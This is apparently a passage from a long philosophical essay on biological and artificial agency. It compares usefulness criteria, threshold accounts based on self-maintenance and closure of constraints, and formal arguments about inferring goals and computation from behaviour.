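The complaint that agency is ascribed too freely is much weaker against a goal model stated in advance. Before the Picasso tadpoles grew up, an observer could have predicted that their misplaced organs would keep moving until the face was normal. That prediction could have failed, because the organs might have ended up somewhere else. The bare claim that a tadpole "has agency" rules out no outcome, so it earns no score under the criterion. The complaint would refute the criterion only if every goal model were equally empty, and the tadpole model makes a prediction that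 can be tested.

### Work that other explanations already do

DiFrisco and Gawne also argue that agency adds nothing to explanations of behaviour, because mechanisms explain how an organism's behaviour works and natural selection explains why the organism came to have those mechanisms. For example, the bacterium *E. coli* prefers glucose, but when glucose is scarce and lactose is available, it switches on a cluster of genes for digesting lactose. Two regulatory proteins respond to the two sugars, and the network has two stable states, which biologists can model and test without calling the switch a choice. Some heated fluids also switch between stable patterns of flow, and hardly anyone would call that a choice.

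DiFrisco and Gawne argue that mechanistic explanations routinely account for the influence of a whole on its parts, which defenders of agency often say they can't do. For example, a neuron's voltage opens and closes the channels in its membrane, and the channels change the voltage. We can understand this loop without crediting the voltage with agency. Saying that a wound heals because healing is the body's goal doesn't help much, since we can't use it to predict when repair will fail or lead to a tumour.

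DiFrisco and Gawne suggest a psychological reason why people keep ascribing agency anyway. In a 1940s film by Heider and Simmel, two triangles and a circle move around a box, and viewers describe one triangle as chasing or bullying the others. DiFrisco and Gawne admit that this tendency does not by itself make any particular ascription wrong. Philip Ball, in *A response to 'Biological agency'*, adds that the viewers are partly right, because there is agency behind the film, that of Heider and Simmel, who designed the movements to suggest a story.

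Ball mainly replies that agency is something to explain, not a rival explanation. Chemists can describe photosynthesis as light absorption followed by a series of electron transfers, but no one concludes from this that photosynthesis is an empty concept. Natural selection gave foxes the goal of catching hares, but we can't predict from that which way a particular hare will turn, or whether a fox that has just eaten will give chase. Ball concedes that some writers on agency have claimed too much.

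He is right that the origin of a goal doesn't explain how an animal pursues it. But the comparison with photosynthesis is too generous, because biologists can measure photosynthesis and list its steps. Agency has no comparable theory, as Quanta Magazine points out. The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell and his colleague Henry Potter, who take agency seriously, say that it needs one, and Potter would start by finding ways to measure its different dimensions. Okasha says in the same article that agency often seems "no more than a fancy synonym" for plasticity, the ability to respond differently in different circumstances, which biologists have long studied under that name.

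Bourrat and Barron take a middle course. They ask whether something is a candidate for goal-directedness separately from whether explaining it by a goal is useful. The usefulness criterion merges these two questions. They value goal explanations for their brevity, but a brief explanation can omit critical details and point researchers to the wrong conclusion. In wound healing, for example, "the tissue closes the gap" replaces a long list of signals between cells, but it leaves out what a doctor needs to know when the repair goes wrong. Lee, in *What is cognitive about plant cognition*, similarly suggests that a cognitive view of plants may be more useful as a guide to research than as a verdict on whether plants are cognitive.

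If ascribing agency to a system does little to predict or explain its behavior, the usefulness criterion already gives that system a low score. DiFrisco and Gawne are closer to this view than their rhetoric implies. They accept that ascribing agency yields very basic predictions, such as that an organism will avoid damage and an ordinary object won't, but they think this helps only when nobody knows how the system works. They also say that agency applies only where psychological explanations are useful, which for them means people and possibly other animals with complex nervous systems. This is nearly the usefulness criterion, applied much more strictly. Their argument about *E. coli* is then a reason to give the bacterium a lower score, because the two-state model both predicts the switch and explains how it happens.

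The usefulness criterion would have more trouble accommodating a stricter test. In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda proposes that an account of agency should find a place for agency among causes and show that it is indispensable to explanation. Ascribing a goal to a thermostat saves a tenant some effort, but an engineer can explain everything the device does without mentioning a goal, so usefulness to the tenant would not be enough to make the thermostat an agent under this test.

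The usefulness criterion can also ascribe too little agency. It gives no agency to a system whose goal model has no advantage, so it rules out agency that is real but has no explanatory use. If a neuroscientist could predict every movement a woman makes from the state of her neurons, the goal model would no longer be more accurate, but it would be very odd to say that she had stopped being an agent. A defender of the criterion can answer that her goals still give a far shorter description of what she does. This answer works only if a model's usefulness includes brevity as well as accuracy.

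## Threshold accounts of minimal agency

A neuroscientist can get better at predicting a woman's movements without the woman changing. Threshold theorists think that her agency shouldn't change either, so their conditions for having any agency depend on how she works, not on which model predicts her best.

### Three conditions

People in cognitive science and robotics readily called a small wheeled robot an agent because it could move around an arena. In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) wanted a stricter standard. They started from the ordinary idea that an agent does something by itself, according to some goal or norm, in an environment. From this they drew an influential list of three conditions, which they call individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

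Individuality means that the system marks itself off from its surroundings. A living cell does this by making and repairing the membrane around it, so its boundary doesn't depend on an observer. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it convenient to group them. The parts of a clock hold together, but a person still has to say what belongs to it as a clock.

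Barandiaran and colleagues support this condition with a regress argument. If an agent's boundary exists only because an observer drew it, then the observer, who is also an agent, needs another observer, and so on without end. The argument shows that some agents must draw their own boundaries, but not that all must, since an observer with a boundary of its own could draw the boundaries of everything else.

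Interactional asymmetry means that the system is a source of what happens between it and its surroundings. Energy is a poor test of this, because a gliding bird is doing something even though the wind supplies nearly all the energy. Testing statistically whether changes in the system precede and predict changes in the surroundings is no better, because somebody diving off a cliff and somebody falling off it are physically almost alike after the first split second.

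Barandiaran and colleagues settled on a weaker idea, modulation. Let *S* be the state of the system, *E* the state of its surroundings, and *Q* the conditions under which the two affect each other:

d*S*/d*t* = *F*<sub>*Q*</sub>(*S*, *E*)

d*E*/d*t* = *G*<sub>*Q*</sub>(*S*, *E*)

Δ*p* = *H*<sub>*T*</sub>(*S*), where *p* belongs to *Q*

The equations for *S* and *E* have the same form because each side affects how the other changes. The asymmetry is in the equation for *p*, which is one or more of the conditions in *Q*. During some period *T*, the system's own state changes *p*. The diver's leg muscles change the conditions from standing on rock to falling through air, and gravity then produces the motion. Someone blown off the cliff by a gust falls in the same way without having made that change.

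Normativity means that the interaction can succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the system itself. Planets don't meet this condition, because they cannot fail to follow the law of gravity. The tremors of Parkinson's disease meet the other two conditions because they start in the patient's own body, but they don't serve or respond to any standard of the patient's.

Asymmetry also matters. A kitten being warmed by its mother is an individual, and the warmth meets its needs, but the mother is doing the warming. A bacterium swimming toward food meets all three conditions. It maintains its own body and drives its own movement by rotating its flagella (long filaments on its surface), and finding food keeps it alive.

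These verdicts apply to activities, so a kitten that is not an agent while its mother warms it may be one a minute later, when it crawls toward her. The formal definition makes a system an agent "for a particular coupling" with its environment. The system must be a network of processes that depend on one another, so that each would run down without the others. It must also change the coupling in ways that help keep some of those processes going.

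Barandiaran and colleagues acknowledge a gap in the definition. They want the whole organism to be involved in regulating what it does, but they are unsure how to classify a reflex, which may help an animal while working independently of the rest of its body.

### Closure of constraints

The philosophers Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio give a more exact account of how processes can depend on one another, based on the idea of a constraint. Nahas and Sachs, in *What's at Stake in the Debate over Naturalizing Teleology?*, illustrate this idea with a cannon. Exploding gunpowder would normally release its energy in every direction, but the barrel channels it into launching the ball and stays much the same afterward. Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, state the distinction in general terms. Processes are the changes going on in a system, and constraints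 act on those changes while staying the same for as long as the process takes.

People have to make barrels and mend them when they wear out, but a cell makes and mends itself. Jaeger (2023) describes how in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*. The cell's metabolism makes proteins and fats. The proteins fold into working shapes only if the chemistry inside the cell is right. The membrane and its transport proteins maintain that chemistry by letting in nutrients and removing waste, and they are made of the fats and proteins that metabolism produces.

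Each constraint in the loop depends on another and helps to maintain another, an arrangement called closure of constraints. The cell is closed only in this sense, since it would die without a steady supply of matter and energy from outside.

For Moreno and Mossio, as Fulda explains, agency consists of the constraints within closure that regulate the system's dealings with its environment. A bacterium's flagellum steers it toward food, the food feeds its metabolism, and the metabolism maintains the flagellum. The goal of this cycle is the continued existence of the whole organisation. Mossio and Bich (2014), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, contrast this goal with the purpose of a knife, which comes from a designer or user and isn't to keep the knife in existence.

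A candle flame is a harder case than a knife. Its heat melts the wax, the wick draws the wax up, and the burning vapour produces more heat. Jaeger groups flames with hurricanes and eddies, which use up differences in energy without building structures to channel that energy. He has a point, because a candle maker has to supply the wick. But Mossio and Bich report that theorists disagree about whether such systems constrain themselves in some minimal way. Nahas and Sachs also discuss the worry that a flame might achieve closure if a researcher chose its constraints differently.

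### Other places to draw the line

Biologists and philosophers use "agent" in several senses, each with a different threshold, and Okasha distinguishes four. In the minimal sense, an agent is anything whose behaviour has an internal cause, so a beating heart counts. In AI, an intelligent agent senses its environment and changes its behaviour in response. Economists call an agent rational if its choices are consistent enough that it behaves as if it were maximising some quantity. Philosophers of action usually require an agent to act because of its beliefs, desires and intentions.

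Okasha thinks the AI sense of "agent" comes closest to what biologists mean when they call organisms agents. But it also covers thermostats and the immune system, so it can't explain what is special about organisms. He suggests that it leaves out autonomy, which Moreno and Mossio are trying to define.

The philosopher Tyler Burge tries to single out organisms more directly. He attributes what he calls primitive agency to the behaviour of whole organisms and not to their subsystems, so a rat's running can count as agency but its heartbeat does not. Okasha reads him as also meaning to exclude bacteria. A rule about whole organisms would exclude the face of a Picasso tadpole too, no matter how reliably its organs end up in the right places. Burge's threshold therefore directly challenges Levin, who draws much of his evidence from tissues.

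Jaeger sets the threshold for agency at self-manufacture. Every organism meets it, even without thoughts or intentions. A computer program does not, because people supply its instructions, objective and data. Jaeger accepts that programmers can simulate a self-producing system, but he thinks the simulation would still not be an agent, because a program doesn't build the chip that runs it, whereas a cell's genes specify the enzymes that read them. He argues that installing the program in a robot would not make it an agent either, as long as it ran on an ordinary digital computer.

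The contrast between a cell and a chip is real, but Jaeger's point about where goals come from is weaker. Suppose a laboratory built a bacterium from scratch to feed on spilled oil. People would have chosen its goal, but it would make its own parts like any other bacterium, so it would be an agent by Jaeger's test. The test therefore has to be about how a system works now, regardless of who made it. Jaeger also predicts that software will never match people's general intelligence. Software's failure to pass his test can't establish that, because a machine could outperform people at a task without making its own parts.

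The table shows how six systems fare under three of these thresholds: the three conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues, Jaeger's requirement of self-manufacture, and the AI sense of "intelligent agent".

| System | Three conditions | Self-manufacture | Intelligent agent (AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | No: no activity of its own keeps it in existence | No | No: it senses nothing |
| Candle flame | Probably not: it sustains itself but doesn't regulate its exchanges | No: it doesn't build its own constraints | No: it has no sensors |
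| Thermostat | No: people set its standard | No | Yes |
| Bacterium | Yes, when it swims toward food | Yes | Yes |
| Plant | Yes, when it grows toward light | Yes | Yes |
| Software agent | Not as people usually build them, but possible in principle | No, if it runs on a digital computer | Yes |

The flame is the least secure entry. Its heat makes the air rise, which pulls in fresh oxygen and keeps the flame burning. This might be the flame altering its exchange with the air, or it might just be part of that exchange. Barandiaran and colleagues concede that the modeller often has to choose between two such descriptions, which is one way an observer's frame can affect whether something counts as an agent.

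The clearest disagreements concern the thermostat and the software agent, which sense and respond but don't maintain themselves. Barandiaran and colleagues exclude any system that only meets standards set from outside, such as a program that maximises a function somebody else fixed. They don't require an agent to be alive, however, and suggest that a robot could qualify if its activity maintained its own organisation of behaviour.

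Barandiaran and colleagues might count a program as an agent if it earned money, rented servers and replaced the ones that failed. Its processes would depend on one another and would stop if the program failed to regulate its dealings with the world. Jaeger couldn't count it as an agent, because it would still be software running on digital hardware.

### Vague lines and degrees above them

The line that Levin calls arbitrary could just be vague, like the one between Latin and Italian. Fulda gives the example of viscosity, a fluid's resistance to flowing. There is no exact number of molecules at which the concept begins to apply, but honey is plainly more viscous than water, and physicists need the concept. A line with borderline cases is arbitrary only if there is no good reason to separate the clear cases on either side.

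A condition can also be necessary even though systems meet it to different degrees. A rectangle's width and height can be as small as you like, but if either is zero, it has no area. Agency could depend on individuality, asymmetry and normativity in a similar way. It would then vary smoothly among systems that have all three and be completely absent from a rock.

This picture supports much of the continuum theorist's view. If flames and simple chemical networks meet each condition to a slight degree, they have a slight degree of agency, and the threshold is much lower than most threshold theorists would like. Threshold theorists need a reason to think that self-maintenance makes a larger difference than this picture implies.

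Lighting a fire suggests how a threshold can exist without anyone choosing it. If damp kindling loses heat faster than it produces it, the fire goes out, and if it produces heat faster, the fire spreads. The rate of heating varies smoothly, but the two outcomes differ in kind. Similarly, a cell's network runs down if it repairs its parts more slowly than they decay. The point where repair catches up with decay depends on the cell itself, unlike an arbitrary rule that agents must have at least a thousand neurons.

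The threshold for self-maintenance may not be sharp. A network may sustain itself at one temperature but not at another, or for an hour but not a week. The first living things may also have long depended on their surroundings for repairs that cells now carry out themselves. Chemists who build protocells, which are simple cell-like compartments, may be able to find out how abrupt the change is.

Barandiaran and colleagues allow for degrees above the threshold. They say that normativity can be stronger or weaker, and they describe agency as expanding in space and time. The bacterium *E. coli* registers only whether the concentration of a chemical is rising or falling, not its own movement through space. Honeybees may find their way back to the hive by restoring a remembered series of views, which gives them an order of places without distances. Some insects, birds and mammals also use distances,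 and people can represent space and time in symbols. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) describes a similar progression from self-maintaining protocells to human autonomy.

This is close to Levin's light cone, and such a mixed view can accept much of what he says about organisms. He and Resnik also set a minimum for agency, so the two sides disagree mainly about whether control alone can make a system an agent or whether the system must also maintain itself.

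### Why self-maintenance?

The best argument for requiring self-maintenance is that a cell falls apart if it stops working, so some events are good or bad for its own continuation. Barandiaran and colleagues take this idea from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who thought that an organism has to keep acting to exist. When a thermostat breaks, its metal strip stays where it was, so the failure matters only to the people in the house, who get cold.

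The step from what a system needs to what it ought to do is harder. A flame needs oxygen, but hardly anyone would say that it fails by its own standard when the oxygen runs out. Fulda argues that survival is the wrong kind of standard for judging actions. A cheetah turns left because the gazelle did, and would have turned right if the gazelle had gone right. The goal of catching the gazelle determines which turn is appropriate, while the cheetah's need to eat to live does not.

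Fulda also complains that judging actions by survival makes success and failure all-or-nothing. An animal can miss an insect, or get slightly too warm, without dying. Barandiaran and colleagues have a reasonable answer. Their definition requires only that an action help maintain some of the system's processes, and they allow an agent to correct an imbalance long before it becomes dangerous, so a missed meal can count as a small failure.

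Their answer does not cover the male antechinus, which mates so intensely that its body breaks down. Jaeger explains most self-sacrifice as being for the sake of offspring or relatives, but that standard comes from natural selection, not from the animal's own self-maintenance. Mossio and Bich reply to evolutionary accounts in general that selection presupposes organisms that can already maintain themselves. That is true, but a chess player also has to breathe in order to play, and breathing isn't the standard for a good move. Similarly, an agent that must maintain itself to have any goals can still have goals that aren't about maintaining itself.

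Barandiaran and Rama (2025), in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, try to fill the gap by finding self-maintenance in behaviour itself. A habit strengthens the connections that produce it. They compare a single habit to a parasite, but think that a large network of habits that support one another can form an identity with needs distinct from the body's.

Goals organise this web of habits. Barandiaran and Rama call them second-order constraints because a goal shapes which habits come into play instead of triggering one particular movement. They picture behaviour as a ball rolling over an elastic surface, with the goal as a valley that draws the ball in. The ball's movement reshapes the surface, and the valley disappears once the agent has what it wanted.

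Threshold accounts set minimal requirements for how goal-directed behaviour starts, continues and stops, so that end states such as death don't automatically count as goals. The agent must begin the behaviour in relation to a goal. While acting, it must be able to compensate for disturbances or switch to another method. When it stops, it must move on if it has succeeded. If it has failed, it must try again, adjust or give up in a way that fits its other goals.

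Their example is a partygoer who wants ginger ale in a favourite kind of glass. There is none in the refrigerator or the pantry, so the partygoer tries a shop. The brand has sold out there, but a café has some. After each failure, the partygoer tries another way of reaching the same goal. A wind-up toy that keeps walking into a wall also repeats itself, but its repetition does not depend on a goal.

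This account explains everyday failure better, because the partygoer could come back without a drink and be in no danger. But a thermostat meets surprisingly many of the same requirements. It starts the furnace when the room is cold, compensates for an open window and stops when the room is warm. It has no other way to heat the room if the furnace breaks, and heating the room does not serve any wider goal of its own. Those differences are important, but they are largely about how flexible and layered its control is. They don't show that a system must maintain itself before it can have a goal.

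*Agency as Internal Control* (Babcock and McShea, 2024) instead bases agency on control within a hierarchy. McShea and his colleagues also measure goal-directedness by degrees of persistence and plasticity in both organisms and artefacts, and they see a missile following heat and a bacterium following sugar as directed in the same way. Nahas and Sachs object that a measure which ignores a system's internal organisation can't show that the organisation is unimportant. They think a biologist modelling behaviour may not need to distinguish the missile from the bacterium, but a philosopher asking how minds fit into nature may need to.

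Self-maintenance is a good test of whose goal a system pursues. The bacterium searches for food to maintain itself, while the missile's search for heat serves whoever fired it. Self-maintenance is less convincing as a test of whether a system is steering toward a goal at all, since the missile plainly seems to do that without maintaining itself. Fulda recommends using both accounts, taking behaviour to identify the goals and closure to explain how a physical thing can have them. On a mixed view like this, self-maintenance could determine which systems pursue goals of their own, and the quality of their control could determine how much agency they have.

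### What counts in a hybrid

The 2009 definition counts one of Levin's hybrids as an agent if its steering helps to maintain the network that does the steering, regardless of its proportion of living cells. A woman with a pacemaker easily qualifies because her actions still keep her body going. Her body can't repair the device, but she depends on it somewhat as she depends on food.

Cultured neurons could steer a robot around a room while a technician feeds them. The neurons are alive, but the driving does nothing to keep them alive, so the robot is not an agent with respect to its driving. It could become one if engineers made it drive to a station to collect nutrients for the neurons. Barandiaran and colleagues allow that the robot might be an agent even when a technician feeds the neurons, since the neurons might form patterns of activity that the driving helps to sustain. An experimenter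 could test for this by disconnecting the neurons from the wheels and seeing whether the patterns fade.

If agency depends on where a system's food comes from, two robots might behave alike over a short trial and only one would be an agent. They might take the same path, recover from the same bumps and respond to the same signals, and the same goal model would predict and control both equally well. A threshold theorist who cares about whose goals they are can accept this result, but it is a serious problem for anyone who wants agency to explain how the robots move.

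## Whether any behaviour can be fitted with a goal

The usefulness criterion judges the two robots only by how well a goal model works, so it is open to DiFrisco and Gawne's complaint that an observer can find a goal to fit whatever happens. A proof of a few lines shows that even a rock has a goal model that is never wrong, so a good fit can't be evidence of agency.

### A goal for every policy

A system's policy is a complete rule for what it does after every possible history, where a history is everything that has happened so far. A utility function assigns numbers to possibilities, with higher numbers for the ones the system prefers. The AI researcher Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, gives a recipe for a utility function that suits any policy:

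*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the policy takes action *a* after history *h*

*U*(*h*, *a*) = 0 otherwise

A system that follows the policy earns 1 at every step, the most any policy can earn, so the system perfectly maximises *U*.

Suppose someone watches a rock for ten seconds and treats each second as a step at which the rock can either stay or move. The rock stays every time, so *U* gives it 10 points. A rock that rolled once without being kicked would have earned only 9. Kicking the rock doesn't refute the model, because the rock's policy includes rolling after a kick. *U* gives a point for that too, so the rock again earns the maximum score.

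Shah was responding to people who argued that a very capable AI would avoid choices that are bad by its own standards, so we should model it as maximising expected utility (the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). They concluded that it would pursue goals in a dangerous way. Shah's recipe shows that this doesn't follow, because a system that does nothing dangerous can maximise a utility function too. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the same point about past behaviour. Whatever a system has done, it could have a utility function that ranks that history above all others.

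One response is to allow only goals about outcomes, such as where the rock ends up, and to exclude goals about which action follows which history. This blocks the recipe, but the rock's behaviour still fits the goal of staying where it is. Any behaviour also fits a goal that values all outcomes equally, because no action could then be a mistake.

Dennett's lectern, with its wish to stay at the centre of the civilised world, is much like this rock. Dennett objects that the description predicts nothing new, and that he and his audience "tailored the beliefs and desires to fit in a quite unprincipled way". The second objection is better. Somebody who had never seen furniture might learn something from hearing that the lectern wants to stay put, but would learn just as much from hearing that it stays put. We could also replace the lectern's supposed belief about civilisation with a belief that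 there are wolves in the corridor, and the prediction would be the same.

*U* is an extreme case of tailoring. To work out what *U* rewards, an observer has to look up what the system does, so nobody can use *U* to predict what the system will do.

In a less obvious case that Dennett also describes, an electrician told him that lightning always wants to find the best way to the ground, but sometimes gets tricked into taking the second-best path. The electrician advised him to protect an underground water pump by giving the lightning a better, more obvious path. This advice is useful, and the electrician did not tailor it to a past strike. So if lightning is not an agent, the reason must be something other than tailoring.

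### Separating goals from planning

People have goals, but they forget things, misjudge risks and give in to temptation, so their behaviour is an imperfect guide to what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider a computer that tries to infer a person's goals from behaviour. They make the task as easy as they can by giving the computer the person's whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise.

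They describe the person with two parts. A reward function *R* scores each action in each situation, and a planner *p* turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's good sense and all of their biases. If π is the person's policy, a planner and reward function fit the person when

*p*(*R*) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for every policy π and every reward function, there is a planner that produces π when given that reward function. Their proof uses a planner that ignores its reward function and always produces π. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any goal.

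That planner is silly, and we might expect Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, to rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of something by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. If a planner and reward function fit a policy, applying the planner to the reward function produces the policy with very little extra code, so the pair can't be much simpler than the policy.

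Several silly pairs of planner and reward come close to this limit. One combines the planner that always produces π with a reward of zero for everything. Another is Shah's recipe, in which a greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for doing what π does. A third makes that reward negative and has the planner minimise it, which describes a person who hates everything they do and always picks the worst option.

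The same reversal works on a sensible description. A missile that closes in on a hot engine can be described as having the goal of reaching heat and being good at it, or as having the goal of avoiding heat and being very bad at it. These descriptions are about equally simple and predict the same flight.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that the sensible description of a person is more complex than the silly ones. They give two main arguments. The first is that human biases are intricate. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay, apparently more for chocolate than for wine, and a full description has to include such details. But the policy already contains them. The second, more important argument is that people disagree about which behaviour is irrational even when they agree about what the behaviour is. Choosing one description therefore seems to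 require information that isn't in the policy.

Armstrong and Mindermann's proofs also depend on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible description is the single symbol 0 and every other description is many pages long. They assume a "reasonable" language, in which simple operations such as reversing a sign take little code, but they acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable in general.

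They propose adding assumptions, which they call normative, about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Dennett's intentional stance already includes some. The predictor assumes rationality, revises that assumption downward as needed, and attributes familiar desires to people, such as survival, food and comfort. Assuming rationality rules out the missile that hates heat, but not Shah's recipe, under which the system never makes a mistake. The list of familiar desires has to rule that out. Such a list is easy to write for people, but it is much less clear what belongs on it for a flatworm's tissues.

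Looking inside a system can also help identify its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, but Bob is playing very confidently, and she calls. She may want the money and judge from her cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and judge from his confidence that she will lose. If we could read the procedure in her head, and knew which parts represented the cards and which represented Bob's manner, we could see which she was relying on.

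This result damages the usefulness criterion less than it might seem to. Both descriptions of the missile predict its behaviour equally well, so they give it the same degree of agency and differ only in the goal they assign. Dennett accepts that two interpretations of a system may be about equally good, and thinks this would be an objective fact. But it would be odd to know precisely how much agency something had without knowing whether it was seeking or avoiding heat. In practice, the criterion needs some assumption about rationality.

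### Rocks and walls that compute

Philosophers have had a similar dispute about computation. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) examines Hilary Putnam's 1988 argument. Putnam compared a rock between 12:00 and 12:07 with a simple machine that alternates between two states, A and B. He argued that the rock is never in the same total physical state twice, so we can label all its states in the first minute "A", those in the second "B", those in the third "A", and so on. The rock then goes through the sequence ABABABA, just as the machine does. With different labels, it would match any other machine of this type.

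Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program.

Chalmers replies that a system runs a program only if it would also have responded correctly in cases that did not occur. If a lorry had shaken the ground at 12:03, the rock might have entered a state that has no label. The rock must also be able to enter states matching any machine states that didn't come up during those seven minutes, and go from those to the correct next states. Putnam chose his labels to fit a single run, much as Dennett chose the lectern's desires.

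Chalmers concedes that this requirement is too weak by itself. Any object with a clock and a dial meets it for every machine without inputs. The dial can be any part that stays in whatever position it is put in, and marks on a rock could serve. Machines with inputs are harder to match, but an object with a dial can still meet the requirement trivially if it records every input it receives. A device like this that always outputs 0 would count as running a program that tests whether each input is prime and then outputs 0 regardless.

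He therefore adds that the object must have separate parts that affect one another as the parts of the program do. This rules out rocks and walls. Some false cases remain possible in principle, but the objects would soon have to be larger than the known universe.

Shah's *U* is trivial in the same way as the device that records its inputs. Shah builds it from the whole policy, so it gives the right answer even in cases that did not occur, and Chalmers's first requirement would not exclude it. But an observer who has watched a rock for ten seconds doesn't know its whole policy, and can't say what *U* rewards after a kick. A test on new cases is therefore useful only if the observer has to state the model before seeing those cases.

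Not everyone accepts that unrealised cases should matter. Bishop, in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, answers Chalmers with a more limited argument in Putnam's spirit. Chalmers also mentions a puzzle from Tim Maudlin, who doubts that blocking an unused connection in the brain could change someone's conscious experience. This is a difficulty for theories of consciousness but much less of one for agency, because persistence is a matter of what a system would do if something disturbed it, and a thermostat can still regulate a room that happens to stay at 65 degrees.

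Searle granted that a tighter definition of computation would probably avoid the result that walls run every program, but he still thought that computation depends on an observer's interpretation. Chalmers agrees that people can choose which of an object's computations to describe, but he thinks it is an objective fact whether the object carries out a given computation. Dennett says something similar about the intentional stance.

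### Three demands on a goal

These cases suggest that a goal should count only if the goal model is simple, beats a goal-free baseline and holds under new conditions. None of these requirements is enough by itself.

Requiring the goal to be simple excludes a rock tumbling down a hillside, if the goal assigned to it is to make exactly the bounces it makes. A description of that goal would have to list every bounce, so it would be as long as a record of the fall. But the requirement doesn't exclude a rock at rest, because "it wants to stay here" is very short.

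The baseline excludes the resting rock because "It stays here" is even shorter than the goal model and predicts just as well. It also excludes lightning, because the electrician could give the same advice by explaining that current mostly takes the easiest path to the ground.

Suppose someone insists that the rock wants to be in this spot. We can test this by pushing it a metre to the left. A system with that goal and some means of pursuing it would move back, but the rock stays where we left it, so the goal model fails under new conditions. Its defender could change the goal to "go wherever the forces push you", which would pass every such test. But the new goal only predicts what physics already predicts, so it does not beat the baseline.

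A goal model works much better for a heat-seeking missile. "It heads for the hottest thing in view" is shorter than a list of the missile's turns, and more accurate than predicting that it will fly straight on. The model still works when the target aircraft swerves. If the pilot drops a flare and the missile follows the flare, we learn that its goal was heat and not the aircraft. New conditions can therefore help us choose between possible goals, as well as test whether there is a goal at all.

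A contribution to the LessWrong discussion *grokking the intentional stance* also proposes requiring a goal model to work in unfamiliar situations, and adds that a model that does so will probably have to reflect what causes the system's behaviour. If that is right, usefulness is less superficial than threshold theorists fear, because a goal model that keeps predicting correctly is evidence about how the system works inside. That evidence isn't conclusive, since different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour in every condition tried so far.

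The demands also leave the choice of baseline open. An engineer could say that the missile turns toward whichever side of its sensor receives more heat. This rule mentions no goal, is about as short as the goal model and predicts the turn toward the flare equally well. The missile has considerable agency if the baseline is a model in which it flies straight, but little or none if the baseline is the engineer's rule.

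We can't solve this by using the best possible description as the baseline. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that a planner and reward function can't be much simpler than the shortest program for the policy they produce. If that program were the baseline, no goal model could beat it by more than a small margin, and even people would have almost no agency. Goal models therefore have to be compared with a narrower set of goal-free descriptions, and someone has to decide which descriptions count as goal-free. Counting bits and running formal tests against a baseline make the comparison more precise, but both still require this decision.

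It is also unclear how new the conditions must be. A missile with a jammed fin may fly in circles, and a person under anaesthetic isn't pursuing anything. If a goal had to hold under all conditions, neither would have one, but if it had to hold only when little changed, the resting rock would pass this test too.

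## Whether compression makes degrees of agency objective

A model is useful only to somebody, so critics conclude that grading agency by usefulness makes agency observer-relative, meaning dependent on an observer's interests, knowledge or tools. The main reply is that goal models are useful because of something that exists independently of any observer. A photograph of a clear blue sky compresses to a smaller file than a photograph of confetti, no matter who stores it. Some behaviour may likewise have a short description in terms of goals, whether or not anyone needs that description.

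### Patterns that nobody has to notice

The standard form of this reply comes from Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991). He printed six pictures, each with ten rows of ninety dots. The same program made all six. In each row it printed ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on, which produced five black bars. It then added random noise, more to some pictures than to others. Listing the colour of every dot in a picture takes 900 bits (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question). If there is little noise, describing the bars and then listing the exceptions takes fewer bits. In the noisiest picture there are so many exceptions that this description is no shorter.

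Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". Rewriting one of the noisy pictures as a string of base-16 digits hides the bars from people, but the short description still exists. Creatures with different senses might notice the pattern easily.

A sender can't describe a picture in one letter just by naming it "F", because the friend would need to know which picture each name stands for. Naming every possible 900-dot picture requires names up to 900 bits long. Shah's utility function, which awards a point for whatever the system does, has the same defect, because stating it requires spelling out the behaviour.

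Ten years earlier, Dennett had defended the objectivity of beliefs with a story about Martians, developed from an objection by the philosopher Robert Nozick. These Martians are such good physicists that they can predict everything people do from the movements of particles. To them, people are as simple as thermostats are to engineers. If the Martians never need to mention beliefs or goals, people might seem to have them only relative to less intelligent observers.

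Dennett answers that the Martians could still miss something real. They can predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move as he phones in an order for 500 General Motors shares, but they might not realise that countless other finger movements, or a different broker, would have had the same effect on the market.

He also imagines a human and a Martian competing to predict what will happen after a phone call. A woman learns by phone that the caller is coming home within the hour with the boss and will pick up some wine. The human, who is listening, predicts that a car will soon arrive carrying two people and a bottle. To make the same prediction, the Martian has to trace an enormous number of physical interactions, including the braking that prevents a crash on the way. To a Martian without the idea of a goal, the human's success would look like magic. Dennett admits that the story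 is flawed, because a Martian who competes with a human already treats that human as someone with beliefs and a desire to win.

The stockbroker is the better example. Many different movements would have led to the same sale, and that would remain a fact about the market even if nobody found it useful. The same is true of the goals of the woman whose movements a neuroscientist can predict from her neurons. But Dennett's rule only sorts patterns into real and unreal. A continuum account also needs a measure of how much a goal model shortens the description.

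### Counting the bits

The simplest way to measure this is a two-part code, which Grünwald explains in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*. Let *H* be a model and *D* the data. The total length of the description is

*L*(*H*) + *L*(*D* | *H*)

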